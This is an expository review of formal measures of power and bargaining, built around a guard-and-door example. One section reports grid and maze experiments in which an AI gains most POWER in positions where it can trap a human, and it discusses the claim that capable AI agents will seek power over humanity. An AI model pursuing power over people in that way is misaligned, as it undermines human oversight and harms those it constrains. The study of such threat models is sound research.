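Larger groups are harder to analyse because their members can form different coalitions, and Rausser and Swinnen note that many political-economic models take the coalitions as given. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman study a general value developed by Nash, Shapley and Harsanyi, which measures how much each player's position is worth, including the player's ability to threaten others. They think economists have rarely applied it partly because its definition for more than two players was ad hoc and hard to compute. They derive the value from axioms and give a simple formula for it.

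### Threats without an enforcer

Nash's theory assumes that the parties reach an agreement in which neither could do better without making the other worse off. Bosworth (2022), in *Social Power and Non-cooperative Game Theory*, points out that this assumption leaves out coordination failures. For example, consumers may together have enough money to win tighter regulation of business, but each has a reason to let the others pay. In the eighteenth century, Caribbean slaveholders kept control of their plantations even though the people they enslaved outnumbered them ten to one.

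Such failures matter for the question of who governs. Dahl studied this question in New Haven by counting which groups won policy disputes, but some conflicts may never reach city hall because the people who would lose can't organise. Bosworth worries that without a principled way to decide which coordination problems count, radicals will study those that favour the wealthy and conservatives will study those that voters overcome.

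Bosworth therefore extends Harsanyi's approach to *non-cooperative games*, in which nobody enforces agreements. In Bosworth's account, threats and offers are credible because of people's reputations for punishing and paying, and these reputations have tipping points. *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) proposes a measure of bargaining power for the same kind of game.

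The threat case has a simple tipping point of this kind. If the guard thinks A will carry out his threat with probability q, he expects to lose 10q by refusing and 2 by opening the door, so he tries to open it only if q is above 0.2. A small loss of reputation that lowered q from 0.21 to 0.19 would reduce M from 0.98 to 0. Greater strength can make up for a poor reputation. With a penalty of 1,000 instead of 10, the tipping point is 0.002, so A could keep control even if the guard thought A was almost certainly bluffing.

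A rival's threat can also defeat A's. Suppose the rival threatens to make the guard lose 30 if he *does* open the door. He would now lose 32 by opening it, so he refuses and accepts A's threatened penalty of 10. A's threat is as strong as before, but M is 0 and A's POWER over the door is 1/2. To regain control, A would need a penalty above 32. The guard is worse off whoever wins, because he lost only 2 under A's threat alone and now loses at least 10.

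Rivals can also compete by changing how much others depend on them. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Great Game*, model two dominant countries that trade with each other while competing for power over the rest of the world. Each has to consider how profitable a trade is and how it will affect both countries' power over everyone else. One policy in the model is containment, in which a dominant country limits what it sells to its rival and uses its power to demand that other countries buy less from the rival.

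## POWER in games with several players

Harsanyi's measures take account of what the guard wants, and POWER can too if we calculate it for a game rather than a Markov decision process. Stavrianos proposed a way to do this in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, as part of a project that Turner mentored. The project aimed to make precise the intuition that agents with conflicting goals end up competing for power, so that one agent's gain is another's loss.

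### Goals as types

A *Bayesian game*, introduced by Harsanyi in the late 1960s, is a game whose players may not know one another's goals. Each player has a *type*, which determines how much he values each outcome. The players' types are drawn at random from a distribution they all know, and each player learns only his own. The players then act at the same time, and each gets a reward that depends on his type and everyone's actions.

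A strategy in such a game gives the probability of each action for every type the player might have. A *strategy profile*, written σ, lists all the players' strategies, and σ₋ᵢ lists those of everyone except player i. If player i has type tᵢ and takes action aᵢ, his expected reward is

$$f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(t_i,a)\mid t_i,a_i\right]$$

where a stands for everyone's actions together. The average runs over the types that the others might have, given tᵢ, and over any randomness in how they act. Stavrianos defines player i's POWER as

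$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]$$

This is the average reward player i would get across his possible goals if he always played a best response to the other players' strategies. The formula has no discount rate because the game lasts one round.

In a comment on the post, Turner says he first thought of power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts. He dropped this for a simpler analogy, which treats what the other players are doing in a one-round game as the agent's situation, just as the current state is its situation in a Markov decision process.

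Stavrianos illustrates the definition with a team project. Your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage whatever you want. On most teams it is somewhere in between, because each member's goals partly agree with yours.

The definition can handle the guard who anticipates A's wishes, which single-agent POWER could not. If the guard knows from his type whether A would like the door open or shut, A's POWER is 2/3 with the obliging guard, 1/2 with the indifferent one and 1/3 with the hostile one. Single-agent POWER was 1/2 with all three. The values now differ because the guard's behaviour can vary with A's goal, as long as the two players' types are correlated.

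But A also has a POWER of 2/3 if the guard happens to share A's tastes and opens or shuts the door to please himself. In Barry's terms, A is lucky to have such a guard. To distinguish a guard who agrees with A from one who obeys A, we would have to know what the guard would do if A's goal changed and the guard's did not, and the distribution of types contains no such case.

Turner later added a warning to his copy of Stavrianos's post. He now thinks it a mistake to treat the reward signal used in training as the goal of the resulting system. This matters less for the definition, which needs rewards only to score outcomes, than for predicting what a trained system will do.

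### The constant-sum theorem

In a *constant-sum game*, the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, whatever their types and actions. Stavrianos proves that in such a game

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma) \ge c$$

with equality exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts with one player of one type. The reward from his best action is at least the average reward from the actions he actually takes:

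$$\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i}) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\sigma_i(t_i)}\left[f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Averaging both sides over his types turns the left side into his POWER and the right side into his expected reward under σ. Adding up over the players then gives

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\Big] = c$$

because the rewards sum to c in every case. The two sides are equal only if no player, whatever his type, ever takes an action that is worse than his best one. But then everyone is playing a best response to everyone else, so σ is a Nash equilibrium.

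A player's POWER is their expected reward plus the reward they forgo by not playing a best response. In a constant-sum game, the players' expected rewards add up to a constant c, so any excess of their total POWER over c is the total reward they forgo.

In the game of *matching pennies*, for example, A and B each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so c is 1. Each player has only one type, since each just wants to win. The figures below, like those for the other coin games and for doors, are new calculations from Stavrianos's definition.

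| A's strategy | B's strategy | A's POWER | B's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails, evenly | Heads or tails, evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always heads | Heads or tails, evenly | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always heads | Always tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both players mix evenly, neither can win more than half the time, and the sum of their POWER is 1. If A always plays heads while B still mixes evenly, each still wins half the time. But B could win every time by playing tails, so his POWER is 1. A still can't win more than half the time, so his POWER remains 0.5.

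The extra 0.5 consists of the games that B could win but doesn't. They count towards B's POWER because he could win them, and towards A's because A currently wins them. Stavrianos describes the reward lost through a mistake as "double-counted" in this way. The same thing happens in chess between two beginners. A perfect player could beat either of them, so each has the POWER to win, although they can't both win the same game.

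#### Does better play make POWER scarcer?

Stavrianos uses the term *power-scarcity* for the general idea that, in games with several players, one player tends to gain POWER at another's expense. He expects POWER to become scarcer as agents get smarter, because each loses the chance to profit from the others' mistakes. In a reply to a commenter, he says this happens because improving your own play lowers your opponents' POWER and leaves yours unchanged.

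The claim about your own POWER is true by definition, since the formula for a player's POWER leaves out his own strategy. But the claim about opponents isn't true in general. In the table, B improves his play when he switches from mixing to always playing tails, because he then wins every game instead of half of them. Yet A's POWER rises from 0.5 to 1, since A could now win every game by playing tails too. POWER becomes scarcer when players become harder to exploit, but it can become more plentiful when they only learn to exploit one another, at least until they reach an equilibrium.

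One commenter on the post was underwhelmed by the theorem, because it seemed obvious that better play in a constant-sum game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it had not been obvious to him, since he had expected the players' POWER to sum to a constant whatever they did, and had not believed Stavrianos at first. The commenter took Turner's original intuition to be that POWER measures whether a player will win, whereas it measures how well a player could do if everyone else kept playing the same way. The commenter had missed this distinction on first reading, and seeing it made him somewhat more enthusiastic.

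The same commenter observed that much of the difficulty is now hidden in the strategy profile. Stavrianos's definition, unlike one that assumes the worst of everyone, requires knowing the other players' strategies, which can be hard to work out. The commenter acknowledged that Nash equilibria are a partial answer.

Someone else found it strange that a group should have more POWER in total the worse its members play. He suggested measuring each player's "useful power" as their share of the total. In the second row of the table, A's share would be 1/3 and B's 2/3. Turner thought it misleading to force a quantity to be constant when it isn't. He suggested that our naive intuitions about power are wrong here, but the commenter was not persuaded.

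The problem seems to come from adding the players' POWER together. Each player's POWER describes a change that player might make alone, and these changes may be impossible to combine. For example, two people running for the last seat on a bus may each be able to get it if the other stumbles, but it would be odd to infer that they have two seats' worth of power between them. Useful power has the same problem because it divides by the same sum.

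### Influence on another player's plan

A's POWER depends on the other players' strategies, but we hold those strategies fixed when we find A's best response. The definition therefore excludes any influence A has over which strategies the other players adopt.

POWER can reflect some of A's influence over another player if that player's strategy is a contingent plan. In the threat case, we can treat the guard as choosing a plan, such as "open if threatened", at the same time as A decides whether to threaten. If he chooses that plan and still errs one time in a hundred, A's POWER is 0.663, as before. If he instead plans to refuse whether or not A threatens, the door still opens one time in a hundred, and A's POWER is 0.5.

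A guard who makes no errors can follow either plan in equilibrium. A prefers the first, and in practice much of an employer's power comes from getting his staff to follow such a plan. He might dismiss one guard as an example to the next, or commit in advance to carrying out his threats. Turner mentions commitment in his comments, giving the example of a driver in a game of chicken who tears off his steering wheel so that the other driver has to swerve. He considers this a real kind of power over other reasoners, but outside the scope of the project.

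We could add A's commitment to the game as an earlier move and include the guard's response to it in his plan. This would credit A with the effect of committing himself. But the guard's larger plan would be held fixed just as the original was, so A's influence over it would still be missing.

At any given profile, the definition also gives A the same POWER whether or not he would really dismiss anyone, because his willingness to do so is part of his own strategy, which the calculation leaves out. That willingness does affect whether giving way is a best response for the guard, so A might not keep his POWER for long if he is bluffing.

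Writing as midco, Stavrianos also proposed a companion measure called IMPACT, which comes closer to Dahl's M. The IMPACT of an action on an outcome is how far the action moves the expected outcome from what we would expect knowing only the action's direct causes. If A threatens the guard half the time, the door opens half the time overall. Threatening the guard then has an IMPACT of +0.49 on the probability that the door opens, and not threatening has an IMPACT of −0.49. These differ by 0.98, which is M.

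The reference to causes prevents a mistake that March warned about. In one of midco's examples, a referee tosses a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. People who shout "heads" always win, but shouting has no IMPACT, because the coin determines both the shout and the win.

midco proves that IMPACT is scarce too, in that the variances of each variable's IMPACT add up to no more than the variance of the outcome. For the door, the outcome's variance is 0.25, of which A's threats account for 0.2401 and the guard's errors for 0.0099. These shares depend on how often A threatens the guard. If he always did, his threats would have an IMPACT of 0 because we would already expect them, even though he could control the guard just as well. midco conjectures in an informal and unreviewed write-up that IMPACT amounts to a change in POWER. IMPACT is also defined for a fixed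 strategy profile, so it is no better at measuring A's influence on the guard's choice of plan.

### Conflict and coordination

In constant-sum games, the players' interests are completely opposed. At the other extreme are *common-payoff games*, in which all players always get the same reward. Stavrianos suspects that the players' total POWER is as high as possible in these games, and hopes to connect the two extremes with a measure of how well the players' goals agree.

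Players with identical goals can have little POWER because they fail to coordinate. Suppose we change matching pennies so that both players get 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can improve on an even chance of matching by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium and each has a POWER of 0.5. The sum is 1, the same as when they were opponents. If both always play heads, the sum is 2.

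In a follow-up, again with Turner as mentor, Stavrianos separated the two problems. If uᵢ(a) is player i's reward when the players take the actions a, then

$$\sum_i u_i(a)\ \le\ \max_{a}\sum_i u_i(a)\ \le\ \sum_i \max_{a} u_i(a)$$

The left side is the total the players get. The middle is the most they could get in total if they coordinated perfectly. The right side is the total they would get if every player could have their favourite outcome at once. The gap between the left and the middle measures how far the players fail to coordinate, and the gap between the middle and the right measures how much their goals conflict.

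When both players mix evenly, the three quantities are 1, 1 and 2 in matching pennies, so the whole shortfall is due to conflict. In the common-payoff version they are 1, 2 and 2, so the whole shortfall is due to poor coordination. The prisoner's dilemma has both problems. Suppose the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. When both defect, the three quantities are 2, 4 and 6.

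The follow-up measures alignment as the middle quantity minus the right one. This difference is 0 when the players' favourite outcomes coincide and negative otherwise. The covariance of the players' rewards is another candidate measure, but it is 0 whenever nobody acts at random, however strongly the players' interests conflict.

The measure is sensitive to outcomes that hardly matter, as Stavrianos acknowledges. In matching pennies it is −1. If we added two extremely unlikely outcomes, one worth 1,000 to A alone and one worth 1,000 to B alone, it would fall to −1,000, even if the players never came near either. It also depends on the units, since it would be −2 if a loss were worth −1 instead of 0. Stavrianos does not claim to have found the right measure, and leaves open how it relates to the scarcity of POWER. A more basic limit for studying power over others is that it gives a single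 number for the whole game. That number would be the same whether A could dictate every move B makes or B could dictate every move A makes.

### A human and an AI that learns faster

Both the theorem and the follow-up concern single-round games. Extending POWER to longer games raises the same difficulty as the threat case, because there may be several Nash equilibria and a player's POWER can differ between them. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) report experiments that avoid the choice between equilibria by assuming that the players learn in a fixed order. Their work is relevant to the claim, which Tarsney also examines, that capable AI agents will pursue power over humanity because power is useful for many goals.

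The players are a human and a powerful AI. The human first learns the best policy for each reward function he might have, in a world where the AI moves at random. These policies then stay fixed while the AI learns its own best policy against each of them. This setup assumes that an AI would learn so much faster than a person that the person would hardly change while the AI was learning.

If π_H is the human's policy, π_A the AI's, and R_H the human's reward function, the human's POWER in state s is

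$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi_H}_{R_H}(s\mid\gamma,\pi_A) - R_H(s)\right]$$

where the average is over pairs of reward functions for the two players. The formula for the AI is the same with the roles reversed.

The two formulas look alike but measure different things. The AI's policy is the best one available against the human, so its POWER is an attainable value. The human's policy was the best one available before the AI began to act on its goals, but it may no longer be. His POWER is the value he gets by keeping that policy, even though he might be able to do much better, so it is not strictly an option-based measure.

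#### On a small grid

In the simplest experiments, the two players move around a three-by-three grid. They can share a cell, so there are 81 joint positions. Each player has a separate reward for every joint position, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

When the human and the AI always have the same rewards, their POWER is necessarily equal in every position. The human benefits when the AI has more freedom. He even has slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI at the centre (0.921) than at the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI makes better use of the central cell for him.

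When the human's and the AI's rewards are independent, the human has most POWER when he is at the centre and the AI is in a corner. The AI also has most POWER at the centre, but the human's position has little effect on it. Across the 81 positions, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's is about −0.5, so positions that give one more POWER tend to give the other less. Harris and simonsdsuo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", since it arises between players whose goals are unrelated.

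If the players have identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise, the correlation between their POWER stays negative until that probability reaches about 0.2. This figure depends on this way of mixing identical and independent rewards.

The players compete even though they can pass through each other, because each joint position has its own reward. Every step the AI takes changes what all the cells are worth to the human, so he has preferences about where the AI stands, and the AI likewise has preferences about where he stands. If each cared only about its own cell, each player's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation over all 81 joint positions would be exactly 0. The "independent goals" in these experiments therefore include goals that concern the other player, and these cause much of the conflict.

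#### In a maze

The larger experiments use a maze with 31 cells. In some of them, the players cannot share a cell, so one can block the other. The table gives the correlation between the two players' POWER when their rewards are independent.

| Discount rate γ | Players may share a cell | Players may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

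For short-sighted players, the ban on sharing a cell reduces the conflict. Without the ban, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is next to him in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI is farther away at a junction, where it has more choices. With the ban, these figures are 0.640 and 0.651, because an AI next to him is now in his way. The AI also loses POWER when the two are close together, so both have more POWER when they keep apart.

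For far-sighted players, the ban makes the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and the AI can trap the human inside if it reaches the entrance in time. The AI's POWER is highest in the positions from which it can do this, and the human's POWER is much lower in those positions than in nearby ones. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this effect appears rather suddenly, at a discount rate somewhere above 0.9.

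This is the clearest case of power over another agent in the experiments, and the AI's POWER reflects it. This is presumably because the rewards depend on where the human is, so being able to hold him in place gives the AI more outcomes to choose from. An AI that cared only about its own position would gain little from keeping him there. As with the guard's savings, A's control over another agent raises his POWER only if the modeler lets A's possible goals depend on the other agent's situation.

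Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs from a few examples rather than a systematic study. They always started the AI with random moves, and early tests suggested that this choice affects the results fairly strongly.

Whether threats work depends on this choice. Suppose the guard learns first, while A threatens and dismisses people at random. A then dismisses the guard no more often after a threat than without one, so the guard learns to ignore threats. When A later learns to pursue his goals, the guard's habits no longer change. M is 0, and A's POWER over the door is 1/2, the same as if he had no influence. A can still stand in the guard's way, as the AI does in the corridor. But the guard never learns that A now carries out his threats, so A, the player who learns faster, gains nothing from being able to dismiss the guard.

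## Measuring power by changing an agent's goals

A's POWER over the door is the same whether the guard obeys him or merely shares his tastes. To tell these guards apart, we can change A's goal, keep the guard's goal the same, and see whether the door moves. Görlach and Motz measure bargaining power with this kind of comparison. They replace one player's preferences with another player's, find the new equilibrium, and record how far the outcome moves. Their measure lets every player respond to the change, whereas Stavrianos's version of POWER holds the other players' strategies fixed.

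### The formula and its axioms

Outcomes alone often don't reveal who has influence. Suppose three allied countries must respond to an attack. One is hawkish, one is dovish, and the third wants a measured response. If they agree on a measured response, the third country may have dictated it, or the other two may have compromised. If the policy would have been almost the same had the third country been hawkish, that country had little influence.

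Let v_n(u) be player n's expected utility when the players act on the preferences listed in u. We always use n's actual preferences to judge the outcome, even when n acts on different ones. Let u^{n→m} be the same list with m's preferences in place of n's, and let 1_m be the list in which everyone has m's preferences. Player n's power is

$$\rho_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m}\frac{v_n(u)-v_n(u^{n\to m})}{v_n(\mathbf{1}_n)-v_n(\mathbf{1}_m)}$$

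The numerator is what n would lose if n acted on m's preferences. The denominator is what n would lose if *everyone* switched from n's preferences to m's. The sum covers the K different sets of preferences among the other players, leaving out any for which the denominator is 0.

A player for whom each of these fractions is 1 has as much influence as all the players together. Görlach and Motz define a *local dictator* as someone whose preferences, whatever they are, lead to the same outcome as if everyone shared them. He may not always get his way, because chance may limit what anyone can do. He is called "local" because his position may depend on what the others want. For example, a chairman may be able to decide a vote only when the rest of the committee is split.

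Görlach and Motz prove that this is the only formula that satisfies five axioms. Two of them fix the scale by giving a power of 0 to a *null player*, whose preferences never affect the outcome, and a power of 1 to a local dictator. Under the axiom of *compound games*, if a public lottery decides which of several games is played, a player's power is the average of his power in those games, weighted by their probabilities. This axiom applies only when the players would get the same payoffs in each game if they all agreed. Under *proportionality*, if a small change in preferences has the same effect in one game as a large change has in another, the player has proportionally more power in the first. Under *invariance to irrelevant extensions*, a researcher can consider additional hypothetical preferences without changing anyone's power.

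The result applies only if the players disagree and can jointly affect the outcome. Power can then be negative. In one example, three players with ideal points of 0, 0.5 and 1 choose a point between 0 and 1. Player 1 makes an offer to player 2. If player 2 rejects it, he bargains with player 3 and they settle on 0.75, halfway between their ideals. Player 2 likes 0.25 exactly as much as 0.75, so player 1 offers 0.25 and player 2 accepts. If player 3 had wanted 0.5 instead, player 2 could have held out for 0.5, which is closer than 0.25 to player 3's actual ideal of 1. Players 1 and 2 each have a power of 0.5, and player 3 has −0.25. Player 3's power is negative because his goal weakens player 2's resistance to player 1. Dahl's M can be negative for a different reason, as with a father whose son does the opposite of what he asks.

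### Getting the cake without influence

Two players divide a cake, and each wants as much as possible. With probability 0.9, player 1 gets the whole cake and the game ends. Otherwise, player 2 proposes a split, and if player 1 rejects it, they both get nothing. In equilibrium, player 2 proposes to keep everything and player 1 accepts. Player 1 gets 0.9 of the cake on average, but his power is 0, because the outcome would be the same if he wanted player 2 to have the whole cake.

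Player 2 expects only a tenth of the cake but has a power of 1. If he shared player 1's preferences, he would give the cake away whenever he could, and even a group united behind him could not get him more than a tenth. In Barry's terms, player 2 has all the decisiveness and player 1 is lucky.

Player 1's preferences can matter, because he can destroy the cake by rejecting the split. If he would rather destroy the cake than accept less than half, he would get half whenever player 2 made the proposal. His power is 0 only because the formula replaces his preferences with player 2's, and not with spiteful or proud ones.

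### The guard again

The following calculations for guards and doors are new. Suppose A wants the door open, the guard wants it shut, A's threat is credible and nobody makes mistakes. Then the door opens. If A had the guard's preferences, he would make no threat and the door would stay shut, so A's power is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1. If the guard had A's preferences, the door would open as before, so the guard's power is 0.

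A's power is also 1 over a guard who is so afraid of dismissal that he opens the door without waiting for a threat. In that case M was 0 and POWER was 1/2, because both measures hold the guard's behaviour fixed. Here we let his behaviour change with A's goal, and he would shut the door if A wanted it shut.

The measure can also distinguish obedience from agreement, but this requires a third person. Suppose A and the guard both want the door open, and a neighbour who has no influence wants it shut. If A came to share the neighbour's wishes, an obedient guard would shut the door, so A's power over him is 1. A guard who was pleasing himself would leave it open, so A's power over him is 0. Without the neighbour, the measure would be undefined, since A and the guard want the same thing.

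Under this measure, the guard's disobedience also lowers A's power, but his mistakes do not. If he errs one time in a hundred regardless of what he wants, the numerator and denominator for A are both 0.98, so A's power is still 1. If instead he fails to hear the threat one time in four, and then does as he likes, A's power is 0.75 and the guard's is 0.25.

However, these measure influence over the door, not over the guard. If we replace the guard with a lock and add a neighbour who would like the door shut, A has a power of 1 and the neighbour has 0, just as A and the guard had. In the second-route case, A again has 1 and the guard 0, so we can't tell whether A controls the door through the guard or directly. The size of the penalty doesn't affect these values either, as long as it is enough to make the guard comply, whereas Harsanyi's measures of strength depend on it.

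In the seizure case, A's goals never affect the door. If the guard's goals can affect it, A is a null player with a power of 0. If the guard tosses a coin regardless of his goals, nobody has any influence and the formula divides zero by zero. But if the outcome is who ends up with the savings, A's power is 1.

### Voting power as an average over preferences

A voter is *pivotal* if changing his vote would change the result. Given what the others want, a pivotal voter is a local dictator and has a power of 1, while any other voter has a power of 0. Görlach and Motz average these values over a distribution of preferences to measure the power that the voting rules give someone before anyone's preferences are known.

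If the distribution makes every combination of preferences equally likely, the average is the *Penrose–Banzhaf index*. If it instead makes every number of supporters equally likely, from none to all, and every group of the same size equally likely, the average is the *Shapley–Shubik index*.

For example, suppose Ann has two votes, Bob and Carl have one each, and a motion needs three. Ann is pivotal unless Bob and Carl both oppose the motion. If every combination of votes is equally likely, they both oppose it in one case out of four, so Ann's Penrose–Banzhaf index is 3/4. Bob is pivotal only when Ann is in favour and Carl is against, so his index is 1/4, as is Carl's. The Shapley–Shubik index gives Ann 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. In a committee of three with equal votes, each member's Penrose–Banzhaf index is 1/2, the same as the M we calculated for each member over the committee's decision.

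The same averaging works for more complicated rules. Görlach and Motz consider a committee that sends bills to a legislature of three members. If the members can't amend the bill, the committee's average power is 0.64 and each member's is 0.11. If they can amend it and the committee can only refuse to send it, the committee and each member have an average power of 0.24. If the committee must send a bill that the members can amend, the committee has no power.

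Before averaging, changing one agent's goals at a time can make every agent look powerless. If all three members of an equal committee support a motion, none of them is pivotal. The two interchangeable guards discussed earlier raise the same difficulty, because A loses no POWER if only one of them stops obeying. *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making* (Görlach and Motz, 2023) found something similar in European Union legislation from 2009 to 2019. The European Parliament had more influence than either the European Commission or the Council of Ministers alone. But the Commission and the Council usually wanted similar things, so each could rely on the other's veto, and together they had far more influence than the Parliament.

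### Which preferences should we try?

In 2004, Napel and Widgrén introduced the idea of measuring power by shifting preferences. As Görlach and Motz describe it, their measure applies to outcomes on a line and uses *marginal* shifts, in which a player's ideal point moves only slightly. Görlach and Motz object that a small shift can miss influence that a larger one would reveal.

Their example has two players with ideal points at 1 and 2, and a status quo of 2.5. Player 1 makes a single offer, which player 2 can accept or reject. Player 2 accepts anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so player 1 offers 1.5. If player 1's ideal moved from 1 to 1.1, he would still offer 1.5, so his marginal influence is 0. But if his ideal moved to 2, he would offer 2.

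In 2022, Lojkine proposed finding every outcome that could arise in equilibrium under some preferences a player might have, and measuring the player's power by the size of that set. This is close to counting options, because the set contains what could happen if the player wanted it. Unlike with reachability, the other players respond anew to each goal the player might have.

The table compares these ideas in the example above. The numbers are new, except for player 1's marginal influence and the two values of 0.5. Those for Lojkine's measure are based on the assumption that each player wants an outcome as close as possible to some ideal point.

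| Measure | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement in the outcome per unit of a small shift in the player's ideal | 0 | 2 |
| Length of the set of outcomes over all the player's possible ideals | 1 | 1.5 |
| Görlach and Motz's power | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a powerless onlooker whose ideal is 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The last row shows a weakness. The onlooker can't affect anything, but the formula now also includes the case where player 1 wants 1.2. He would still offer 1.5, so this comparison contributes 0 and halves his average. The invariance axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the set of players stays the same.

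De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, makes a different criticism, that Görlach and Motz let the researcher choose which preferences are relevant. They do call the definition intentionally vague, but the formula uses only preferences that some player actually has, so this choice doesn't affect the result. The researcher does have discretion over whom to count as a player and, when averaging, what probability to assign to each combination of preferences.

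Lojkine's measure depends much more on the list of preferences. In the threat case, A can get the door open or shut. If the list includes preferences under which the guard would rather be dismissed than open the door, he can too. Each then has two outcomes, and the measure no longer distinguishes the person making the threat from the person receiving it. If the list includes only preferences under which the guard would rather open the door than be dismissed, he has one outcome. Neither list is plainly wrong, since the guard is able to refuse but the threat makes him unwilling to.

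There are practical problems too. Görlach and Motz point out that working through every possible preference is rarely feasible, and that there is no obvious way to measure the size of an unbounded set of outcomes.

#### Power over whom?

De Luca proposes his own fixed set of preferences, in which each player puts a positive or negative weight on every player's payoff, including their own. A player can then be selfish, altruistic or antagonistic to any degree. In the simplest version of De Luca's measure of player i's power over player j, everyone else stays selfish, and we take the difference between j's payoff when i wants only to help j and when i wants only to harm j. We then divide this by the difference it would make to j's payoff if everyone, including j, switched from helping j to harming j.

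In the seizure case, A's power on the guard is 1, because A alone decides whether the guard keeps his savings. In the threat case, if A wanted to harm the guard, A could only make him open the door, and the guard would lose 2. If the guard also wanted to harm himself, he would refuse and lose 10. A's power on the guard is therefore 2/10, or 0.2. With a penalty of 1,000, A's power falls to 0.002, although the threat is stronger. The measure seems better suited to what A can do to the guard's welfare than to how firmly A controls the guard's choice.

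*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) keeps the idea of a set of outcomes and divides the set by whom the outcomes concern. It studies *strategy-proof* mechanisms, which turn people's reported preferences into an outcome in such a way that nobody gains by lying. An agent's influence is the set of outcomes she can bring about by changing her report. Her influence over outcomes relevant to herself is her *freedom*, and her influence over outcomes relevant to others is her *power over* them. For example, if Ann chooses one of two rooms and Bob gets the other, Ann has the freedom to have either room and power over which one Bob gets, while Bob has neither freedom nor power over Ann. If each of them could fall back on a third, identical room, Bob would gain some freedom and Ann's choice would constrain him less.

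#### Should preferences matter at all?

*The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* rejects the whole approach. It argues that power is a generic ability to affect outcomes, so it depends only on the *game form*, meaning the rules without anybody's preferences.

One of Görlach and Motz's applications gives some support to this objection. In their model of a couple, husband and wife each divide their time between paid work and housework that benefits them both. If the wife's wage is low enough, she stays at home and the husband works full time. His power is then 1 and hers is 0, because she would also stay at home if she had his preferences. Her power is 0 even though the rules allow her to take a job, because at that wage they both want her to stay at home.

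Mill is another difficult case. He had legal power over his wife but didn't want to use it. If she wanted the same thing and they were the only two players, the measure would be undefined. If we added a neighbour who believed in controlling wives, we could give Mill the neighbour's preferences and find that he had power. It would be odd if Mill's power depended on having such a neighbour.

Averaging over many preferences avoids this problem and makes the measure more like one of general ability. But it is also reasonable to ask how much someone's wishes matter given what everyone now wants, and the unaveraged measure is suited to that question. For example, a party with a fifth of the seats may have a lot of influence in a divided parliament but none if its rivals agree.

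### Obedience without a ruler

Changing people's goals one at a time may also fail to find who is responsible for obedience. Basu (1986), in *One Kind of Power*, describes an unwanted ruler whose subjects keep one another in line. A person is disloyal if he refuses to cooperate with the regime *or* maintains relations with someone disloyal. Let n be what he gains by refusing, k the ruler's direct punishment, and d the cost of being ostracised. If he expects everyone else to stay loyal, he will obey whenever

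$$n - k - d < 0$$

Suppose n is 5, k is 0 and d is 8. Refusing would leave him 3 worse off, so he obeys, even though the ruler does nothing to him. Everyone else reasons the same way, and those who would ostracise him would do so to avoid being ostracised themselves.

Basu also works this out for an economy in which each person owns one good and needs some of every good. Suppose three people each have 4 units of their own good, and each person's utility is the product of the amounts he consumes. If each gives the king 1 unit, they trade the rest and each end up with 1 unit of every good, for a utility of 1. Someone who refuses can't trade, so he has none of the other two goods and a utility of 0. Without the tribute, each would have 4/3 units of every good and a utility of about 2.37.

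The tribute could survive without a king, as a ritual that everyone dislikes. Basu uses this to interpret Václav Havel's account of a "post-totalitarian system", in which each person is both a victim and a supporter. The people who obey the king may not be those who care most about his favour. In another version of the model, people in an outer province refuse to pay the tribute because they don't need to trade with anyone loyal, even though they may mind the king's displeasure more than those who pay.

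If people would keep paying tribute regardless of what the king wanted, replacing his preferences with a subject's changes nothing, so his power is 0. That seems right, since he is as unnecessary as Dahl's street-corner commander. If a subject's preferences were replaced with the king's, the subject would still pay, so this comparison gives the subject no power either. Yet the subjects' expectations about one another keep everyone paying. They could end the tribute by refusing together, but Basu suggests that trying to organise a refusal would count as disloyal.

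The king's power would be real if people ostracised whoever disobeyed his *current* orders. He could then redirect them by changing his mind, even if he punished no one himself. We can't tell these two kings apart by watching people pay, so we need to know what would happen if the king wanted something else.

### More than one equilibrium

If each person expected the others to defy the king, they could all stop paying, so the same preferences can support obedience or defiance. But Görlach and Motz's formula requires a single prediction for each set of preferences, so when there are several equilibria, they suggest assigning a probability to each and using the expected utilities.

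The threat case without errors has two equilibria, one in which the guard gives way and one in which he holds out. If the first has probability q, A's power is q and the guard's is 1 − q. Treating the equilibria as equally likely gives A and the guard each a power of 1/2, but this assumes an answer to the most important question, which is whether the guard believes he can hold out.

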